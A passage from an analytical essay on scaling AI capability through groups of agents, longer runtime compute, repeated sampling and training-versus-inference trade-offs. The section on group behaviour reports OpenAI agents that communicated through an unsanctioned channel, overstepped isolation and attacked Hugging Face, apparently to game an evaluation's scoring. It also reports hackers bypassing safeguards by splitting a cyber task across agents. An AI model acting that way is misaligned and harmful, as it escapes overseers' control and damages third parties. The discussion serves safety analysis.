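The limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once should start higher for AI copies than for people, because new instances can begin with the same weights and context and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell thinks this could produce a large one-time jump in the limit. After that, progress would depend on how quickly the limit rose. If it rose as fast as the number of AI researchers, it would never constrain them. If it rose much more slowly, automated research might speed up growth once without making it accelerate indefinitely. He says researchers have barely studied which is more likely,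 and he proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time.

### Groups against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large controlled comparison of single agents with four kinds of group. It covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks that required many steps and tools. In *independent* groups, the agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs. *Centralised* groups had a coordinator that assigned and checked work, *decentralised* groups debated until they agreed, and *hybrid* groups combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. All the agents had the same tools and instructions, and each group shared roughly the same computing budget as a single agent.

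| Tasks | Best group, compared with one agent | Worst group, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes, so the 81% gain in financial analysis means the average score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a sixth set, which involved typing commands into a computer terminal, independent groups did 2% better than one agent and centralised groups did 19% worse.

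Financial analysis suited groups because agents could look into different sources at once, while a single agent had to go through them one at a time and reached a limit on how much it could explore. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took a single lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. The group then spent much of its budget on messages.

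Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent groups and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by only about 10% to 30%.

The experiment fixed the budget, so it tested whether splitting a given amount of thinking among several agents works better than giving it all to one. The headcount argument is about adding agents and the computing power to run them, so a loss for the group here doesn't show that a larger group with a larger budget would do worse than one agent. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues built from these results explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicts the best arrangement in 87% of held-out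 cases. The strongest models in the comparison, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old, and newer ones may coordinate better.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the size of the group instead. As groups of agents building web applications grew, the number of tokens each agent used fell at first, reached a minimum at about eight agents and then rose. Total token use rose with every agent added. The group size that minimizes tokens per agent in this workflow may not be the one that produces the best software or finishes soonest.

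Practical advice points the same way. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns customers that people often use groups where a single agent would do better.

### Large groups in 2026

Much larger groups have nonetheless finished projects that would take one instance months or years. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions a processor can run. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, for $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

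In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising that proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days, generating about six billion output tokens and writing 13 million lines of Lean. The only human help with the mathematics came from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, who occasionally told the agents which parts to do first.

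The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped coordinating well. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. It kept a graph linking each theorem to the smaller ones it depended on, so any agent could find an unproved piece that was ready to work on. It also kept statements and proofs in separate files and described each statement in ordinary language, which helped agents find and reuse one another's work.

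Two months later, a much larger group of 1,000 agents at Anthropic reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). One agent led the other 999, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. They used a third as many output tokens as the first group, and their proof was a seventh as long.

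The second group was about nine times faster, but the extra copies can't explain all of the speedup. The group also ran a newer model, and Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas, or smaller results, from the earlier proof. Scaling up also required engineering. When the agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The team solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine.

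Formalisation suits a group of agents unusually well because the human proof already divides the work into many statements and Lean checks each piece. An agent can therefore rely on another's result without trusting its judgement. Both groups also started from a proof that mathematicians had found. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem thought we learned nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

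OpenAI also announced in September that its agents had solved an open mathematics problem in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). With 10,000 agents, that comes to about 100 years of continuous work by one. None of these projects compared its group with a single agent given the same total budget. They are strong evidence of what groups can achieve, but they don't measure how much of the achievement came from working as a group.

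### When a group behaves differently from its members

A group can also behave in ways that tests of its members wouldn't predict. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation would score them. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation discusses this incident and two others in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, and concludes that a group often lacks safety properties that its members have. In one of the other incidents, hackers got past a model's safeguards by dividing a cyber campaign among several agents. An agent that sees only a small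 part of a harmful task may have no reason to refuse it.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might combine into harmful outcomes. It reports that agents work together well when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results, but have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

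### One capability multiplied, or a system of its own?

One way to decide is to ask whether a single instance could do the same work with the same number of tokens, given enough time. One instance could plainly translate a thousand separate letters this way, so a thousand copies only multiply a capability that one already has. The answer is less clear for the 1,000-agent Fermat proof, which used about two billion output tokens. One instance writing 50 tokens a second would take about 15 months to produce that many. It could take each role in turn and wouldn't need to send messages, but it couldn't keep the whole project in its context. It would need notes as well organised as the group's database, and nobody has tested whether it would succeed.

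The earlier Fermat project suggests that organisation matters as well as the number of copies, since Anthropic credits Prove2Me with turning a failing group into a successful one. A group's achievements therefore can't be attributed to the weights alone. But the later group, running a newer model, managed without Prove2Me, so some of the ability to divide and coordinate work is evidently in the weights. The later group's 47 lemmas and list of milestones also made its job easier, however.

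We can reasonably treat a coordinated group as a system with its own capabilities, as people do with a company or a research laboratory. A statement about what the group can do should then specify the model, the number of instances and how they share information. Information sharing matters because the same chips can run 1,200 separate agents or one coordinated group of 1,200. In the July incident, separate agents became a coordinated group by finding a message board, with no change to their weights.

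## More runtime compute on a single task

An operator can use all the extra tokens on one hard problem. The model can reason for longer, writing more steps before it answers. With tools, it can work for hours, running programs, reading the results and deciding what to try next. A long run eventually exceeds the model's context window, so the scaffold (the software around the model that gives it tools and memory) has the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary. The model can also submit an answer, perhaps find out whether it was right, and try again. In repeated sampling, the operator runs the model many times from scratch on the same problem and keeps one result.

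### Repeated attempts

Repeated sampling is the easiest of these methods to analyse, because the attempts don't affect one another. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds has the name *pass@k*:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give it a 99% chance. If the chance per attempt is zero, no number of attempts will solve the problem.

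In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how much repeated sampling improved the results of the models of the time. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open Chinese model, fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults in one attempt. With 250 attempts at each fault, it fixed 56% at least once, while the best system then available fixed 43% in a single attempt. Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000 attempts. Eight Pythia models, which had less code in their training, solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts.

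Ten thousand failures make it likely that *p* is below about 0.03%, but they don't prove that it is zero. Brown and colleagues point out that a model which gives every possible text a nonzero probability would solve everything with unlimited attempts. Pass@k is therefore informative about a model only when *k* is a number of attempts that somebody could realistically run.

The formula also gives the wrong answer for a whole benchmark if we use the average success rate. Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reanalysed the 2024 attempts and found that Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition maths problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

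This spread of difficulty also explains why scores often rise slowly and steadily as attempts multiply. After *k* attempts, a model has probably solved most problems where its chance of success on each attempt is well above 1/*k*, and few where it is well below. With ten times as many attempts, it can solve problems where that chance is about ten times lower. If a benchmark has roughly equal numbers of problems in each tenfold range of success rates, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of points. Brown and colleagues found something close to this pattern over several orders of magnitude.

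### Picking out the right answer

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Using the correct answer also requires a verifier to identify it.

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 are right and pass. About 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones also pass, so an accepted answer is right only about 17% of the time. More attempts add right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so they can't raise this figure.

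Iyengar gives a formula that also covers the cases in which the verifier accepts nothing. If *f* is the share of wrong answers that pass, and every right answer passes, the chance of ending up with a right answer after *N* attempts is

$$S_N = \frac{p}{s}\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr), \qquad s = p + (1-p)f$$

Here *s* is the chance that any one attempt passes, right or wrong.

| Attempts | At least one is right | The accepted answer is right |
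|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 16.8% |

For the accepted answer to be right 90% of the time, the verifier could accept only about one in 900 wrong answers. A proof checker such as Lean can meet that standard, so in formal mathematics nearly all of pass@k is usable. Most other checks are much less reliable.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models keep trying short programming tasks until a program passed the usual tests, then checked it against a much larger hidden set. Among programs that passed the usual tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the hidden ones. For some models, the accepted programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so those models can't catch up with GPT-4o by making more attempts.

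Programs that pass the tests can be wrong less often when they come from a strong model, even if the tests miss more of its errors, because it writes far fewer wrong programs. In Iyengar's figures, 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the usual tests, compared with 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak open model. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its errors pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its errors pass, about 12% are wrong.

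Many tasks have no automatic check. Brown and colleagues found that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each of the maths problems instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But accuracy under their best method of choosing an answer, by majority vote or with a scoring model, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, and a majority vote can't pick out a right answer that rarely appears.

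Other models can judge the answers, but they often share mistakes too. Iyengar reports that, on another set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference there, but it added as much as 4.8 points on a set of hard science questions, where fewer wrong answers fooled most of the judges.

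### The AI Security Institute's measurements

The models in those experiments are now old, and most attempts were short. McFadyen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute studied newer models on longer runs. Their main experiment compared three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). All six were released between May 2025 and March 2026, and all used the same simple scaffold.

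They worked on five benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), TerminalBench (tasks done by typing commands), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) and HealthBench (medical conversations, which another model graded against doctors' criteria). McFadyen and colleagues added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. One benchmark had 71 exercises in which the model had to break through a system's security to find hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network.

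On the five main benchmarks, each model ran every task five times without feedback and five times with it. Without feedback, the model learned only that the system had saved its answer. Runs with feedback ended at the first fully correct answer. On HealthBench, the feedback was a partial score. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a separate model stopped the run after three consecutive answers with the same meaning.

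| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

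The gains combine runs with and without feedback, and are measured from the upper end where the usual limit is a range. The last column adjusts for how far each limit rose. This matters for TerminalBench, where the gain was small mainly because the limit rose by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. On HealthBench, by contrast, a limit over 600 times higher produced almost no gain. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the answers may depend mostly on medical knowledge, which more reasoning can't supply, but the scaffold or the grading model could also be responsible.

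The FrontierMath result is the least certain. The study used only 12 problems from the benchmark, so each is worth 8.3 points, and the average gain is about one and a half more problems per model. The gains also varied widely between models. The 12 problems come from the public part of the benchmark, and newer models may have been trained on some of them.

The cybersecurity results matter more for safety. All ten models tested on the 71 exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens, two of the five models levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently levelled off because it couldn't complete the later steps, while Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, had already completed most of the attack.

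On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. A programmer who can run tests can realistically get this kind of feedback, but a scientist working on an open question can't, because nobody knows the answer yet.

Even the runs without feedback had some help of this sort, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, whether or not the model later replaced it. This is equivalent to having a perfect verifier choose among the model's submissions. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

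Most runs also did not use all the tokens available. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and 2% ran out of tokens. The usual 64,000-token limit was clearly too low, but raising the five-million limit would have made little difference to those runs. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback ran out of tokens.

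### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also tested how best to divide a fixed number of tokens. They compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. The first two columns of figures below use each benchmark's full limit. The last column gives the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

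| Benchmark | One long run | Best of ten short runs | Ten do better from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million tokens |

On SWE-Bench Pro, a run has to read a lot of code before it can change anything. If five million tokens are split across ten runs, each run gets only 500,000 and might stop before making a useful change. A question from Humanity's Last Exam needs much less preparation, so starting a new run can help at a smaller token total.

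The results for ten runs assume perfect selection, meaning that the best of the ten answers is always chosen. On HealthBench, an answer counts as a success here if it scores above 0.38, the median in the study, and no patient could tell which of ten pieces of medical advice would score that high. A small pilot suggested that a language model choosing among the answers could recover much of what is lost without perfect selection, at least on some benchmarks.

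Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all did better with one long run than with ten short ones. This is only weak evidence of a trend, since it comes from six models and, for FrontierMath, 12 problems.

### When more work makes the answer worse

On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that each revision turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability *u*, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability *d*. After many revisions, the share of right answers approaches

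$$\frac{u}{u+d}$$

whatever the quality of the first draft. If *u* and *d* are both 10%, the share tends towards 50%. A model that was right 70% of the time at first would fall to 66% after one revision and keep falling. Revision helps in the long run only if the first answers are right less often than *u*/(*u* + *d*).

On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it, so *d* was close to zero. A model can run code to see whether it works, but it has no such test for medical advice. HealthBench also deducts points for some kinds of content, so a model can lower its score by adding to a good answer. McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which longer runs also lowered performance.

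Repeated sampling can also do harm when a wrong answer has bad consequences. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that shipping a faulty program did four times as much damage as shipping a correct one did good. Under that assumption, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computation cost nothing. A model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, so later attempts go to hard problems, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong.

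Using compute to check an AI system's work can also make its results worse. In one of Iyengar's examples, an AI agent that made a single attempt at each software fault fixed 32.5% of them. When another model checked the attempts and discarded those that looked wrong, the figure dropped to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

A higher token limit does no harm by itself, because a model that recognised a good answer could stop there. When a higher limit lowers performance, it is because the model fails to recognise a good answer and keeps working past it.

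### Reach, reliability and efficiency

Newer models usually did better at large budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement into three parts:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its runs.
- **Reliability** is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach.
- **Efficiency** is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

McFadyen and colleagues did this for the five main benchmarks and the 71 cybersecurity exercises. Newer models had better reach on all six, and better reliability on all but HealthBench. They were more efficient on four, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which need more tokens, and this could make them look inefficient. However, the differences in efficiency were similar on the four benchmarks when the researchers compared only tasks that every model could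 solve.

Reach and reliability are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. Suppose an older model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each run. It will succeed at least twice in five runs only about 8% of the time, so the task will usually count as out of reach. A newer model with a 50% chance will pass that threshold 81% of the time. The study would probably record this as new reach, so some of the gain in reach may be a gain in reliability on tasks that older models rarely solved.

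### Was the ability there all along?

These results could mean that the models had the ability all along and small budgets kept the tests from showing it. This reading is most convincing when a run was making progress but ran out of tokens, as could happen on TerminalBench.

The view that extra runtime compute reveals a capability the model already had is less convincing when the gain comes from many separate attempts. Given enough attempts, almost any language model would eventually write a correct proof by luck, but few people would say that it had been able to prove the theorem all along. Anyone who holds this view has to specify how large a compute budget counts and how much help the model may have in recognising a correct answer.

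The other reading rests on differences between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. All of them had the same scaffold and token limits, so the difference presumably comes mainly from their weights. To use millions of tokens well, a model has to detect when an approach has failed, keep track of what it has tried and come up with something new. These seem to be abilities in any ordinary sense.

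The two readings are compatible. A larger token budget moves a model further along its own curve of success against tokens, as extra speed does for Vinge's dog, whereas a better model has a different curve. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord similarly distinguishes training a model to reason more effectively from letting it think for longer. He argues that when developers first turned ordinary language models into reasoning models, most of the improvement came from making the models able to benefit from longer thinking.

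If newer models benefit more than older ones from large compute budgets, a test with a small budget will underestimate the newer models more and could make progress look slower than it is.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic chart

Charts of performance against runtime compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Ord warns in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that a straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress but hides steeply rising costs. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *g* points, gaining another Δ points means multiplying the compute by

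$$10^{\Delta/g}$$

On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the token limit about 78-fold added 12 points. If the trend continued, another 12 points would take another 78-fold increase, to about 390 million tokens per question. At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard output rate, using the whole budget would then cost about $15,600 instead of $200. Most of the models levelled off before five million tokens, so they would need still more tokens to gain another 12 points, or would never gain them.

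Ord's main example is o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. In December 2024 a preview version scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that most people find easy. Its predecessor, o1, had scored at most 32%. But o3's high setting used over 1,000 times as much compute as o1's low setting. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $3 for a person. In April 2025, Ord (2025) noted that the estimated cost of o3's low setting had risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and presumed that the high setting now cost $30,000. He told 80,000 Hours that the model had written as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle.

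OpenAI had not tested the two models at the same cost, so the chart couldn't show how much of the improvement came from o3 and how much from the extra compute. Ord thought that o3 probably did give better results for the money, but considered the chart weak evidence. He also pointed out that Brown and colleagues' brute-force method of repeated attempts produces much the same kind of line. Ord again found, in a separate analysis of Claude Sonnet 3.7 on hard maths problems, that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

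He suggests comparing whole curves instead. If a new model's curve has only shifted to the left, the model does the same things for less money. A steeper curve, or one that levels off at a higher score, is better evidence of progress. Comparing curves requires testing models at overlapping budgets, which McFadyen and colleagues later did. They found that newer models reached higher scores, began to succeed at smaller budgets and, except on HealthBench, then improved faster as the budget grew. Larger budgets and lower costs therefore don't account for all the progress between those generations.

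### What long tasks cost

Costs also affect claims about how long a task AI agents can complete. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon grew with the money available for a task. He divided the cost by the time horizon to get an hourly rate, which he could compare with the $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

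Each model's hourly rate was lowest at a particular task length. The lowest rate was about 40 cents for xAI's Grok 4 and about $40 for o3. Beyond that length, each extra minute became more expensive. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. That is roughly $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, or about 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it still failed half the time.

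Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He called this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best performance was rising exponentially. If so, agents would first complete tasks of a given length at a price few customers would pay, and everyday use would lag behind METR's trend.

Ord's figures probably overestimate the cost of a typical task. The chart shows how much each run was allowed to spend, and a successful run may spend much less. A model's time horizon also depends on its successes with tasks longer than the horizon, so the allowance has to be large enough for those. Dividing the allowance by the horizon therefore gives a figure closer to the price of reaching the model's best performance than to that of an ordinary hour's work. Ord also warned that the chart covered few models and that METR had only estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5,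 which may make them look several times too expensive.

The general pattern doesn't depend on those prices. Every AI model on the chart eventually levelled off as its budget increased, whereas the length of task people could take on grew roughly in proportion to their pay.

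## Exchanging training for runtime compute

A developer who wants better results on a task can train a stronger model or let the current one run longer. If both produce the same score, it is harder to argue that the first adds capability while the second only supplies a resource. This objection is stronger the more freely training and runtime compute can replace each other.

### Measured exchange rates

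The cleanest measurement comes from the board game Hex, in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and each try to connect their own two sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play it. Each network guided a search through possible moves, and Jones changed the runtime compute by varying the size of the search from 1 node to 512. On a nine-by-nine board, a network with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. If *T* is training compute and *R* is runtime compute, players of equal strength therefore lie roughly on the curve

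$$T^{1.18} \times R = \text{constant}$$

because 10 to the power 1.18 is about 15. The trade had limits at both ends. A search can't be smaller than one node, so beyond that point extra training saved no more runtime compute. At the other end, each network's strength levelled off as its search grew.

Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at runtime than in training, and was surprised that one kind of compute could so easily replace the other. He suggested that a search has to find a good move only in the current position, whereas training has to improve play in every position the network might face.

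Whether a developer should use more compute for training or at runtime depends on how many tasks the model will do. For a model with 70 billion weights, a million tokens take 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Raising training compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations takes another 9 × 10²⁴. If the extra training saves a million tokens on each task, it will have saved as much compute as it used after about 64 million tasks. Somebody with one very hard problem would do better to use more tokens at runtime.

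For language models, the usual starting point is a 2023 rule of thumb from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. They expected that a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute at runtime, but warned that the figure varies greatly between techniques and domains.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate, based on the published scores of many models. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. The paper describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold, but the token counts give about 14-fold. The difference in runtime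 compute may be smaller still. If the less-trained models had a third as many weights, each token would take a third as much compute, and they would need only about five times as much compute in total.

These figures compare groups of top-scoring models that differ in more than their training compute. Ruiloba Portilla also compared two more similar open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one had nine times the training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On a test of scientific programming, extra tokens raised its score about five times as fast as the smaller model's, but on a test of using tools to serve customers, the smaller model gained more per token. So the amount of runtime compute needed to make up for less training depends on the task, and where the model with more training also gains more per token, that amount grows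 as the target score rises.

The exchange rate also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that matching the gain from 100 times more runtime compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replied that this estimate is based on little data.

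| Setting | Extra training | Runtime compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 10 times | About 15 times |
| Language models, 2023 rule of thumb | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Science questions (Ruiloba Portilla) | 10 times | About 14 times, counted in tokens |
| Reinforcement learning alone (Ord) | 10 times | About 3 times |

None of these rates holds indefinitely. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, training and runtime compute can often be traded over only a few orders of magnitude, after which each further reduction in one requires a larger and larger increase in the other.

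### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers also use training compute as a common currency for improvements of other kinds. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that developers apply to a finished model, such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds and ways of choosing among several answers. For each technique they estimated the *compute-equivalent gain*, meaning how many times more training compute would have improved the score by the same amount. If *S(C)* is the score of an ordinary model trained with compute *C*, and *S⁺(C)* is its score with the technique added, the gain *g* satisfies

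$$S(g\,C) = S^{+}(C)$$

Most of the techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. When a technique required further training, that training typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same method to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much training compute to match it on three sets of science and maths questions.

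The gain measures a technique's benefit in training compute, without subtracting the compute needed to run the technique. A better prompt and a system that picks the best of 100 answers could have the same compute-equivalent gain, although the second uses 100 times as many tokens on every question. If the ordinary model's curve levels off below *S⁺(C)*, no amount of extra training would reach the higher score, and the equation for *g* has no solution.

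The amount of training needed to reach a given score can also change over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open models to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of initial training. That score changed little between model generations on four of six benchmarks. In mathematics it kept rising, so later models needed less initial training to reach the same score.

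### Putting runtime compute into the weights

A developer can also train the gains from runtime compute into the model itself. The first step, *amplification*, uses a lot of runtime compute to get better answers than the model would normally give. The second, *distillation*, trains the model to give similar answers with less of it. The developer can repeat both steps with the improved model.

The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind described in 2017. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains how it worked. The system began with a network with random weights. Given a board position, the network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, and so chose better moves than the network could alone. After 25,000 games played this way, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search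 had chosen and the results of the games. The improved network then guided another search, which played better again. Ord calculates from the total of 29 million games that there were presumably 1,160 such rounds.

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Ord puts the best human players in the low 3,000s, so the network could play at a professional level without looking ahead. Training had built into it much of what earlier networks had needed a long search to find. But search still added 2,130 points, and by the standard rating formula, a player that far behind wins about one game in 200,000.

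Go suits this method because the rules determine who has won. Mathematics and programming often have similarly reliable checks. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. But in October 2025 he noted that nobody had yet seen a company make the full repeated process work for language models. He thought it might level off after a few rounds or need a larger model each time. Generating the data has become much cheaper, though. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad set of tests falls about 73-fold a year.

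### Does reinforcement learning add ability or save attempts?

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers resembles one round of this process. The model makes several attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. That raises the question of whether the trained model can do anything the original couldn't have done with more attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after such training. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and also tested models on programming and visual problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

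With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the first-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

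Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt but reduce the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and training raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 30%. But with 128 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, which the trained model never solves.

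Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes models find right answers more efficiently without giving them new reasoning abilities, and often narrows the range of problems they can solve. On one competition, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. For contrast, they looked at a Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The Qwen model beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned something from DeepSeek-R1 that more sampling from the base model wouldn't have supplied.

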